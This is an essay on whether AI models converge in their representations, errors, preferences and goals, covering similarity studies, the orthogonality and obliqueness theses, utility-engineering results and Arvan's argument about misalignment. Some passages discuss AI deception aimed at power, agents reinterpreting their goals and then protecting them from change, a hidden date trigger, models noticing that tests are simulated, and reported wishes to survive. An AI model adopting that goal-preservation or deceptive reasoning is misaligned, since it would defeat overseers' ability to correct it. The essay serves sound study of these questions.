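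Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. Ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024, and small errors matter more at short range. That explains why any score would fall, but not why scores fell so much less for pairs of the same type than for mixed pairs.

Part of the difference might be that captions leave things out. Koepke and colleagues tested this by generating descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By that point, it was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when they measured it with CKA, which is dominated by broad differences, but only 51–58% when they compared the full ordering of distances.

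The trend that Huh and colleagues found has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer ones, and plotted their overlap with DINOv2 against their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The line that fitted the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than using the newer models' average for all of them. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

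On the whole, these results support modest convergence. They also fit fairly well with the explanation that models are similar because they share data and design, since the pairs with the most in common, such as two transformers trained on web text, are the most alike. But that explanation is incomplete, because a vision model and a language model have different inputs and training objectives and still sort the world into roughly the same broad categories. This is about what the natural and convergent abstraction hypotheses both predict.

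### Untrained networks

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that trained language models were less alike than untrained ones. If convergence came from learning about the world, training should make networks more alike. The study compared 14 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for versions of the same models with random parameters. Counting shared neighbours gave the same order, with 0.435 for trained models and 0.592 for untrained ones.

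Usama and Chang attribute this to the transformer design. Another reason may be that random processing tends to preserve similarities already in the input. Two problems that share most of their words will stay close together in almost any untrained network, so different untrained networks will place the same problems near each other. Training pulls some of these problems apart because they mean different things, and each network may separate them differently. If this is right, training makes networks somewhat less alike as they move from encoding wording to encoding something more useful.

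Either way, a high score between two language models reading the same text is poor evidence that they share a model of reality. The result casts less doubt on the comparisons between vision and language. An untrained vision model would group pictures by features such as brightness and colour, and an untrained language model would group captions by their words, so there would be little reason to expect their groupings to match.

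Usama and Chang also sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. Representations were more alike on the hardest problems (0.897) than on the easiest (0.830), although a shared grasp of reality should make them most alike where models get the answer right. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems a model spreads its attention thinly over the whole text, which obscures what is distinctive about it. Mathematics showed the reverse pattern, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They think this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so the models that succeed must work in similar ways. Their explanation resembles Minsky's argument that arithmetic has no near neighbours, but they proposed it after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing.

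These scores are not corrected for chance. Small samples inflate CKA, and each group contained only about 200 problems, which may partly explain why both scores are so far above the 0.612 for all 800. Because the two groups are similar in size, comparing them is safer than relying on either score alone.

CKA differed most between stages of processing, averaging 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer became detectable and 0.274 in the later layers. Usama and Chang conclude that language models read a problem in similar ways and then reason about it differently. That may be true, but the difference could have a simpler cause. The last layers prepare the model's output, and models from different families divide text into different word fragments, so their last layers would differ even if they had reasoned identically.

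A study of a chess-playing transformer found a similar pattern when it compared the network with people. Researchers trained simple classifiers to detect human concepts, such as control of the centre of the board, from the network's representations. The classifiers were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate in the deep ones, which do more to determine the move. Humans and chess programs play by the same rules, so a difference in their worlds can't explain the drop. The deep layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store the human concepts in a form that a simple classifier can't read, and the study's results are consistent with either explanation.

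### Similar answers and similar mistakes

Networks that differ inside can still behave alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted the answers to lists of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Alibaba models produced the same one word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several identical phrases to describe a set of iPhone cases.

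In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They report that the answers formed two visible groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) checks these claims. The main problem is the lack of a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.1, but any two answers to the same request will score higher because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treat as highly similar. Ordinary pairs from the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

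They also had a language model label what each of 750 new answers compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, and there were dozens of other comparisons, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Many of the rarer ones came from a few models that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, rivers made up 85%. In a set of answers from the original study, the figure was 90% for rivers and 3% for weaving. There was almost no second group, and rivers were, if anything, more dominant than Jiang and colleagues had described. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

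None of this evidence compares the models with people. "Time is a river" is an old metaphor, and a few hundred English speakers might also choose it most often if asked the same question separately. If they chose it as often as the models do, the models would merely have learned what people say, but if people varied much more, the cause would have to lie in how developers make the models. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, and mention shared data sources and training on text written by other models as possible causes. The world itself seems unlikely to be the cause, since nothing about time makes a river a better comparison than a glacier.

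Questions with right answers need a different approach, because two accurate models will mostly agree simply by being right. If two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still give the same answer about 81% of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract this expected agreement and measure what is left over. If the two models agreed 89% of the time, the adjusted score would be (0.89 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.4. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that a language model used to grade other models tends to favour those whose mistakes resemble its own.

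*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, as expected if models agree because they were built in similar ways. But the errors of large, accurate models were highly correlated even when the models differed in both company and design.

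Shared design is therefore unlikely to explain all of the similarity. Shared data still could, since competing companies train on many of the same web pages, and a popular misconception will appear on many of them. Test questions can also produce shared errors, because some wrong answers are written to be tempting, and anyone who half understands the subject may choose the same one. A few shared errors may even be correct answers to questions with a mistake in the answer key. Such questions make up a larger share of two models' remaining errors as the models become more accurate. So correlated errors are mostly evidence that models share something other than the truth, but a small part of the trend could come from models getting closer to it.

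### Separating the world from the training data

Some philosophers doubt that similarity scores could ever show convergence on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such scores can't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose a network enters the same state whether it processes a picture of a cow or a picture of an empty green field. That state might represent cows, grass, or either one. A second network trained on similar pictures could have exactly the same state, but the match would not show what the state represents in either network. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data develop matching structure, but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues say that representations converge towards the probabilities of events in the world. The paper objects that those probabilities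 are not a representation, so they are the wrong kind of thing for representations to converge on.

The second objection is mostly about wording, since Huh and colleagues could say that networks converge on the best representation of those probabilities. The first is more serious, because cows and grass do appear together in photographs. Finding out which one a network responds to requires an intervention, such as showing it one without the other by placing a cow on a beach. Comparing finished models on ordinary data does not involve such an intervention.

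Interventions already provide some evidence. Usama and Chang cite 2025 work by Li and colleagues, which found that overlap in training data and tasks makes networks more alike. Huh and colleagues cite research in which training data had a large influence on how closely networks matched the human brain. So shared data does contribute to convergence, and the question is whether any convergence remains without it.

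A simulated world could answer this. The experiment in the previous section put very different learners into one world, but two worlds would be better. In world A, red objects float and blue ones sink, whatever their shape. In world B, balls float and cubes sink, whatever their colour. A program records some events in each world as video and others as written reports, and no event appears in both forms. Experimenters then train a vision model on the videos from A, a language model on the reports from A, and a second language model with the same design on the reports from B.

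They would test all three models with pictures and descriptions of objects on dry land, which look the same in both worlds. If networks converge on the world behind their data, the vision model from A should share more neighbours with the language model from A than with the one from B. For example, both models from A should tend to put a red ball near a red cube, while the model from B should put it near a blue ball. If the similarity comes from the networks' design or the style of the records, the vision model should match both language models equally well. Only the world differs between the two comparisons, because both use the same designs and kinds of record, and neither involves a shared event.

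The experimenters could then gradually increase the number of events that appear in both the video and the reports. The rise in similarity would show how much shared data adds. They could also include untrained networks, correct the scores by shuffling, and vary the number of objects to see whether any agreement extends to fine detail.

A positive result would show that networks can converge when trained on a simple world that a program recorded without human choices. It would not show how much of the similarity between today's language models has the same cause. To find that out, researchers would need to know what each model's training data contained, which most companies do not publish.

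## Does agreement about facts bring agreement about goals?

Two minds could share every concept and every true belief and still pursue different final goals, as the chess engines Win and Lose do. Bostrom states this generally in his orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." In a footnote, he limits the thesis to what is logically possible. Giving a superintelligent system a particular goal, including one that respects humans, might still be very hard in practice.

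The thesis is therefore about which goals are possible, and it doesn't imply that strange goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* says this is easy to miss. It finds that two papers argue only that an AI could conceivably have strange motivations, but word their conclusions as if the danger were large enough to matter in practice. Armstrong's defence comes a little closer to practice, because he argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with any goal. But this still doesn't show which goals the AI they build will have.

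Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also defends a stronger version, which holds that the only difficulty in having an intelligent agent pursue a given goal is working out how to achieve it. He asks readers to imagine an alien who pays them a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake shouldn't either.

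Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the same institute, restates the strong version in terms of program length in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). Under this version, an agent's program should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. In Solomonoff's scheme, each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit goal would make an agent about a million times less probable, whatever its intelligence. An observer could then learn nothing about an agent's goal from its intelligence. Taylor doubts this because a goal that reuses parts of the agent's thinking machinery would take fewer bits to add, and that machinery differs between levels of intelligence.

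### What evidence can change

The simplest argument for orthogonality comes from the standard theory of rational choice. An agent gives each possible state of the world, w, a probability P(w). It also has a utility U(a, w), a number for how much it wants the result of taking action a in that state. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w).

New evidence changes P, by the same rule that Anna and Ben used for their coin. Nothing in the rule changes U.

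Suppose two systems advise the operators of a dam. The first aims only to protect the fish downstream, and the second only to produce electricity. Opening the gate early will save 100 fish if heavy rain comes and kill 20 if it doesn't, and it wastes electricity either way. If p is the probability of heavy rain, opening the gate saves 100p − 20(1 − p) fish on average. At first both systems think p is 0.1, which gives −8, so both advise keeping the gate shut. After a storm warning, both think p is 0.9. Opening the gate would now save 88 fish on average, so the first system advises opening it, while the second still advises keeping it shut. The systems agreed about the chance of rain throughout, but learning more made them disagree about what to do.

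This shows only that a mind could work this way, because the theory assumes that probabilities and utilities are separate. Win and Lose have the same structure, since each searches for moves using an evaluation that a programmer can reverse. But a network that learned from practice which move to play in each position may have no separate evaluation to reverse, so someone who wanted it to lose would have to retrain it. Developers often prefer such networks because a learned response takes much less computation than planning from scratch. This is consistent with Bostrom's claim, since the retrained network could exist. But it counts against the strong version, because changing such a network's goal also means replacing much of its skill.

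### The argument from moral facts

Some philosophers think that enough reasoning would change what a mind wants. Their argument has three premises.

1. There are moral facts, which are true whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A good enough reasoner will discover them.
3. Anyone who discovers them will want to act on them, strongly enough to override other goals.

People who think moral judgments only express attitudes, or are true only relative to a culture, reject the first premise. One defender of the argument thinks there is about an 85% chance that moral facts exist, but still considers the orthogonality thesis about as likely to be true as false.

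Much of the debate about the second premise concerns an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or about pain. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be extremely good at prediction and planning, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

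Defenders of the argument reply that a mind able to reason well about everything else should also reason well about what is worth wanting. They see no more reason to expect an exception for ethics than for black holes. They also point out that a very capable AI would have to know a lot of mathematics, which, like ethics, is not about physical objects.

But mathematical mistakes tend to show up, because a false theorem eventually leads to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge. Parfit's man never contradicts himself, and all his predictions come true. The theorem on merging opinions wouldn't correct him, because it concerns forecasts of what people will observe, and he already forecasts Tuesday's pain correctly. For this reason, some people who believe in moral facts still reject the second premise. One of them argues that reasoning leads a thinker towards a coherent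 set of beliefs, but that many sets are equally coherent and she may start out near the wrong one. The defender quoted above answers that reasoning can also reveal deep new truths. That may be so, but it's hard to see how anyone could test whether a machine had this kind of insight.

Followers of Hume reject the third premise, but Bostrom's thesis can survive even if they are wrong about motivation. If some moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent could still have another desire that outweighed them. It might also be extremely good at planning but lack some faculty that a full understanding of morality requires. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

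Defenders of the premise reply that people overcome strong instincts by thinking about them. Intelligent psychopaths are a problem for this reply, since they can know what other people consider wrong and not care. Defenders usually answer that even psychopaths care about their own suffering, and that humans are often too weak-willed to do what they know they should. But people care about their own suffering long before they can reason about it, so that concern is poor evidence that reasoning makes anyone care about anything.

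Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks anyone who accepts it can't regard "education, knowledge, and enlightenment" as ways to make people morally better. He questions the standard example of the paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual story, it masters human moral philosophy to deceive people but never uses what it has learned to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it's "trivial."

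Aaronson also argues that the academics who became Nazis were mostly mediocre, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. Even if he is right about the history, his evidence comes entirely from humans, most of whom have some sympathy for others and dislike being hypocrites. Education can make such people better by showing them whom they are hurting, but it may do nothing for a mind without sympathy. Still, his point is a fair objection to treating the mere possibility of a paperclip maximizer as a forecast.

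Even if all three premises are true, reasoners might not end up with the same goals. Suppose morality requires parents to put their own children first. Two parents who know every moral fact could then compete for the last place at a school. They would share a principle, but each would want their own child to get the place.

### Goals that depend on mistaken concepts

Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents' goals the same. She rejects the "diagonality thesis", her name for the claim that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases, because even ideally rational agents can differ in their utilities and in their beliefs about things they can't test. She also rejects the opposite extreme, the strong orthogonality thesis.

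Her most concrete argument is that agents describe their goals using concepts that they revise as they learn. A goal may therefore depend on a concept that turns out to be confused.

Suppose someone in 1800 builds a machine whose final goal is to get as much caloric as possible into a sealed, insulated container of gas. Many scientists then believed that heat was an invisible fluid, which they called caloric. The machine becomes an excellent physicist and discovers that no such fluid exists. Two real quantities each fit part of the old description, and heating the gas increases both. One is energy, which nothing can create or destroy, as scientists had believed of caloric. The other is entropy, which passes unchanged through an ideal steam engine, as the engineer Sadi Carnot believed caloric did.

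The container has a piston at one end and a wall across the middle, with gas on one side of the wall and nothing on the other. If the machine removes the wall, the gas expands to twice its volume. Its energy stays the same, but its entropy rises by about 5.8 joules per kelvin for each mole of gas. If the machine slowly pushes the piston in against the gas instead, the energy rises and the entropy stays the same. A machine that decides its goal was really about energy will push the piston, while one that decides it was about entropy will remove the wall. A third might conclude that its goal was about nothing, and stop. All three know the same physics, but that knowledge doesn't determine which choice is right.

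The machine needs a translation, φ, that turns each state s in the new theory into a state in the old one. It can then keep its old utilities by using U_new(s) = U_old(φ(s)). Choosing φ is difficult. Taylor has studied this problem and isn't convinced it has a satisfactory solution, though she says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found one.

Many goals would survive a change of theory more easily. Someone who wants a dry house can learn that water consists of molecules and still want the same thing. If Wentworth is right about natural abstractions, goals that refer to natural concepts should usually survive, because better theories will keep those concepts. Goals involving free will or personal identity may be more like the caloric machine's. Taylor notes that people who learn physics sometimes start to think that free will and morality are fake, and then are unsure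 how to apply their old values.

She also argues that intelligence makes preferences more consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with, but less money. A clever agent should notice the problem, so some sets of preferences are hard to combine with high intelligence. However, this restricts the form of an agent's preferences much more than their content, since Win and Lose are both consistent.

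Her evidence from people is weaker. She observes that people who have thought more about ethics are more likely to accept some unintuitive conclusions, such as that having the same atoms is irrelevant to being the same person. But people who like such arguments may spend more time on them, and they read each other's work.

Taylor also questions whether beliefs and goals are always separate. Suppose the dam system that cares about fish gives heavy rain a probability of one half. Opening the gate is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 fish. Another system gives rain a probability of two thirds, but cares only half as much about fish when it rains. Opening the gate is then worth 2/3 × 50 − 1/3 × 20, or about 27, which is two thirds of 40. The value of every other action shrinks by the same factor, so the two systems always make the same choices. Taylor concludes that if beliefs depend on intelligence,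 goals probably do too, though she thinks this argument is weaker than the one from consistency. The example shows that an observer can't always separate a system's beliefs from its goals by watching what it does, but it doesn't show that goals change with learning, because both systems could revise their probabilities after a storm warning and leave their utilities alone.

Taylor's formal model for the middle position is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Two versions of the method can end up with different probabilities for a statement that can never be proved or disproved, but each keeps adjusting its probabilities to fit the others it has assigned. Taylor expects goals to behave similarly.

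Followers of the philosopher Nick Land think goals converge on intelligence itself. In their view, systems that want to become more intelligent for its own sake will outcompete systems with unrelated goals, partly because a paperclip maximizer has to keep translating "paperclip" into each new theory of the world. But a paperclip maximizer would also want more intelligence, to help it make paperclips. Its only disadvantage would be the extra work of translation, which could be tiny.

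Taylor guesses "very intuitively and roughly" that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, but adds that she isn't sure what question this answers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that alignment matters as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. If even a few outcomes are possible and only some match what people value, someone still has to make sure one of those happens.

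### Reasoning about one's own goals

A caloric machine has to rethink its goal because it learned new physics, but an agent based on a language model, which carries out long tasks with little supervision, might rethink its goal simply because the goal was never precise.

Such an agent often needs to ask what its task is for. If a user tells it to make a program faster, it has to work out whether she would accept less accurate results, which depends on why she wants the program. The same habit could lead the agent to ask why it follows users' requests. Its training shaped its behaviour without giving it a definite answer, and several answers might fit. For example, it might decide that it wants to follow instructions, to please the person it is talking to, or to do good.

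Ordinary training may not prevent this. When developers reward an agent for completing tasks, they discourage it from dropping one task to pursue something else, but they also reward it for thinking carefully about what the user really wants. Once the agent stops changing its goals during training, developers have no more failures to penalize, so its resistance to changing them may be only as strong as the training tasks required. The agent might later find a better reason to reconsider its goals than any it met in training. It could also imagine situations far outside its training, such as having enormous power, and work out what its goal would require there.

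Some readers of this argument object that people can think about a goal without changing it. People can ask themselves why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, but they stay thirsty. Developers train models heavily to follow instructions, and this tendency might be just as hard to reason away. Hunger strikers are a partial counterexample. They still feel hungry, but they act on a goal they adopted by reasoning, in some cases until they die.

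An agent that knows its final goals has a reason to keep them, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might change a goal so that others can trust its promises, or because others care what its goals are. It might already want to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. Or it might drop part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and rarely matters. These exceptions don't cover an agent that isn't sure what its goals are. That agent has a reason to work out the best interpretation of its goals and then protect it, so a period of change could end with a goal that is very hard to alter.

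Reflection may narrow the range of goals a single system could hold while widening the range across many systems. Suppose a model's training fits three interpretations of its goal, and 100 copies of the model behave alike because their everyday work never brings out the difference. Each copy then has its own long series of conversations and reflects on its goal. Perhaps 50 copies settle on one interpretation, 30 on another and 20 on the third. Each copy's goal is now more definite, but the copies differ more from each other. If all 100 had settled on the same interpretation, reflection would have narrowed the range both for each copy and across the group.

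There is little direct evidence about which is more likely. In 2024, Lucassen and colleagues studied how GPT-4-era models move between a subgoal and the larger goal it serves, but not what happens when a model questions its top-level goal. Users have reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sometimes claimed to be conscious and to want to survive, but these reports are anecdotal, and the model may just have been playing a character. Researchers could run the 100-copy experiment on existing models. They would need to repeat it with models trained on different text, because agreement might otherwise only reflect shared training text.

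### Do larger models prefer the same things?

Researchers know more about the preferences models state when asked. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 language models 500 possible events, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The method had five steps.

1. Show the model two events, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to answer only "A" or "B".
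2. Ask repeatedly and in both orders, so that a habit of choosing "A" cancels out.
3. Use the answers so far to choose the most informative pairs to ask about next, since 500 events make 124,750 possible pairs.
4. Find the utilities that best fit the model's answers.
5. Compare the utilities of different models.

The fourth step treats the utility of each event as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

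P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The largest models' preferences were very consistent. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and juice, compared with 25% if each preference were a coin toss. In answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also had more similar utilities, and this held across model families.

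Some of this increase would appear even if every model had the same preferences from the start, so it is weaker support than it first seems for the view that knowledge brings goals together. Weak models answer inconsistently, and random noise makes two lists of utilities look less alike. If two models have identical preferences, but only half the variation in each list reflects those preferences, the lists will have a correlation of about 0.5, compared with about 0.95 if 95% of the variation does. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent, so they would need to correct for this before anyone could tell how much the preferences themselves converge.

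Other critics object to making models choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. GPT-4o chose a neutral answer for every pair of countries when one was available, but without that option its choices produced a ranking. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and let them answer that they had none or that it depended, which they did between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Researchers can't simply correct for the effect of forced choice. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, notes that studies consistently find that forced choice changes models' answers, but their findings differ on the direction.

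Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. They found that models often express indifference by always choosing "A" or always choosing "B", regardless of which event is listed first. Averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict the models' other choices much better. But indifference doesn't explain GPT-4o's ranking of countries, because a 50–50 split would not produce a ranking. A model might have a very slight leaning that it follows every time it has to choose. The method would record that as a strong preference, because it measures how reliably a model chooses something, not how much it cares.

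The wording of the questions matters too. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Someone who reran part of the study with its published code got about 6 to 1. When he changed the question to state explicitly that saving one group meant letting the other die, that ratio fell to 1.7 to 1, and the ratio between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Mazeika replied that the original question was about how good each piece of news would be, so the new wording made it a different question. He also accepted that models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to 1.

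These criticisms weaken the ratios more than the finding that models are becoming alike. The order of preferences was stable when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, rephrased them or placed them within long software tasks, although they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and its smaller version. An artefact of the wording probably doesn't explain why large models agree about hundreds of varied events. However, the newest models in the study date from 2024, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

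Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data causes the convergence. This is plausible because people's writing is full of judgments about good and bad, and a model that predicts text better will reproduce those judgments more accurately. The models in the study were also trained further to be useful assistants, and developers at different companies tend to reward similar answers. Some of the agreement also looks more like a product of training than like moral truth. For example, the models have similar, left-leaning political preferences. Shared data and similar training would produce this pattern even if the models were not discovering moral facts, though someone who believes in such facts could say that they are.

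Researchers could separate these explanations by training models on two collections of text that report the same facts but come from societies with different values. For example, writers in one society might praise loyalty to family above honesty to strangers, while writers in the other do the reverse. If shared data explains the convergence, models trained on the same collection should become more alike as they get larger, while models trained on different collections should remain different. If knowledge makes goals converge, the two groups should become more alike as the models get better at predicting and reasoning about the world.

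The study contains some evidence that the same knowledge can go with different preferences. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians. The preferences it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. All of these answers came from the same network, with the same knowledge. The model was only playing roles, so this doesn't show that it had any of these preferences itself. But Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's ordinary answers without much difficulty, by training a small Llama model on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated assembly of US citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training targeted which outcomes the model preferred and included a penalty designed to preserve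 its other abilities.

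## The argument that misaligned goals are unlimited

If training can change what a model prefers without changing most of its knowledge, people need a way to find out which goals a given model has. Marcus Arvan thinks they will never have one. He published what he calls a proof of this in AI & Society and summarized it in Scientific American in January 2025.

1. A language model can learn endlessly many functions, meaning rules that assign an output to every input.
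2. Researchers have to infer which function a model has learned from observations of its outputs and inner workings, and they only ever have finitely many observations.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them just as well and differ from it only later.
4. Misalignment is therefore always far more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

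Arvan gives the example of a system that tells the truth until midnight on 1 January 2026, when it gains power over humanity. No AI took power then, but the example could use a later date. Arvan doesn't think better instructions would help, because a model told to do what is best for humanity might learn to interpret that as keeping people imprisoned, safe from each other.

### Green, grue and quus

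The American philosopher Nelson Goodman published the original version of this puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He coined the word "grue" for anything that is either green and examined before a certain time, t, or blue and not examined before t. Before t, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second claim predicts that emeralds dug up after t will be blue.

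Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on which words a person starts with. Suppose something is "bleen" if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have already used in many successful predictions. This describes fairly well how people reason, but all those successes also happened before t.

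A later puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke is closer to Arvan's problem because it is about which rule someone is following. Suppose a man has never added a number as large as 57. He may have been adding, or he may have been "quadding", which gives the same result as adding when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. His past answers fit both rules, but the rules give different answers to 68 + 57. Kripke's imaginary sceptic argues that even complete knowledge of the man's brain would not settle which rule he meant.

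Developers are better placed with a network because they have an exact record of its parameters. They can run it on 68 + 57 and see its answer, whatever they call the rule that produced it. A network with fixed parameters also can't detect that midnight has passed unless something in its input reveals the date. Testers can therefore show a copy false dates and see whether it starts to lie.

Researchers can't do the same for every trigger. As Arvan points out in Scientific American, no safety test has given a model real power over humanity, so researchers can only simulate such power and hope that the results carry over, and a model might notice the difference. Running the network on every possible input would show what it does in each case, but that would take too long.

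### Vast but finite

Arvan says ChatGPT has about 1.75 trillion parameters, and that users could give it an "uncountably large" number of prompts. He concludes that the number of functions it could learn is infinite "for all intents and purposes". But computers store each parameter with limited precision. At 16 bits each, 1.75 trillion parameters take up 28 trillion bits, so the network has at most 2 to the power of 28 trillion settings, a finite number with about 8.4 trillion digits. The number of functions is smaller, because many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, doesn't change its output.

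The number of prompts is finite too. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and can read a million of them at once, there are about 10^5,000,000 possible prompts of full length. An agent that keeps notes can work through more than a million fragments, but it can't store infinitely many notes.

A network can learn very few of the conceivable rules. A rule that gave an arbitrary yes or no to each prompt would take about 10^5,000,000 bits to write down, and the network has only 28 trillion bits. Nearly all the rules that agree with a set of test results are therefore too long for the network to hold. This limit doesn't rule out Arvan's example, "tell the truth until a certain date", which is short enough to fit easily.

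The number of misaligned functions is finite, but that doesn't make exhaustive testing possible. Arvan compares language models with chess, which by his figures has between 10^111 and 10^123 possible moves. That number is also finite, yet nobody will ever check them all. Whether the number is vast or infinite therefore makes no difference to practical testing, but it matters when he moves from the number of misaligned functions to their probability.

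### What "most" means

If the list of functions really were endless, it would be hard to say what it means for most of them to be misaligned. Arvan matches each aligned function with infinitely many misaligned ones, one for each date on which the system might start lying. But one could also match each misaligned function with infinitely many aligned ones. For example, a system might tell the truth until a certain date and from then on tell it in rhyme, in French, or with a greeting at the start. Both lists are endless, and their members can be paired one to one, as the even numbers can with the odd ones. Depending on the order in which one lists the functions, nine in every ten could be aligned or misaligned.

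Probabilities could give "most" a meaning, but the probabilities of the items on an endless list can't all be equal if they have to add up to 1. A few mathematicians and philosophers would drop the requirement that infinitely many probabilities add up in this way, but that would not help Arvan. If every future date were equally likely to be the one on which a system starts to lie, each date would have a probability of zero, and the probability that the system starts lying within any finite period, even the next billion years, would also be zero.

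Arvan could instead accept that the list is finite. He could then assign equal probabilities and get the result he wants. Suppose a system has to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and a tester checks ten of them. There are 1,024 ways of answering the other ten, only one of which gets them all right. If all 1,024 are equally likely, a system with a perfect test score has about a 0.1% chance of having the right rule.

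But if all 1,024 rules were equally likely, training could not help a system answer new questions. Half of the rules answer the eleventh question correctly and half don't, so a system that had learned ten correct answers would still have only a 50% chance of getting the next one right. Yet language models correctly answer many questions that were not in their training data, far more than chance would allow. Training must therefore have an inductive bias, perhaps towards simple functions, and counting the possible functions cannot show whether that bias favours aligned ones.

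### Harmless changes and failures without a goal

The count also wrongly includes functions that change later without becoming misaligned. A model that began giving its truthful answers in rhyme might annoy someone, but it wouldn't be pursuing a goal that conflicts with anyone's intentions. Other changes would do harm without involving a goal. A model that produced random letters after midnight would be useless, and dangerous if it were controlling a power station.

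A system that lies to gain or use power has to keep its story consistent, notice who is becoming suspicious, and choose actions that serve the same end in thousands of situations. Very few of the possible changes to a function would produce behavior this organized. For example, a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^500 replies that are 100 fragments long, and almost all of them are gibberish. So we can't count misaligned goals by counting the functions that differ from the intended one.

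This reply is weaker for trained models, because training has already filtered out most of the gibberish. The functions a trained model could plausibly have learned are therefore mostly competent. A larger share of those may pursue some goal, and some of the goals may be bad. Arvan would need to argue that misaligned goals are common among the functions that training produces.

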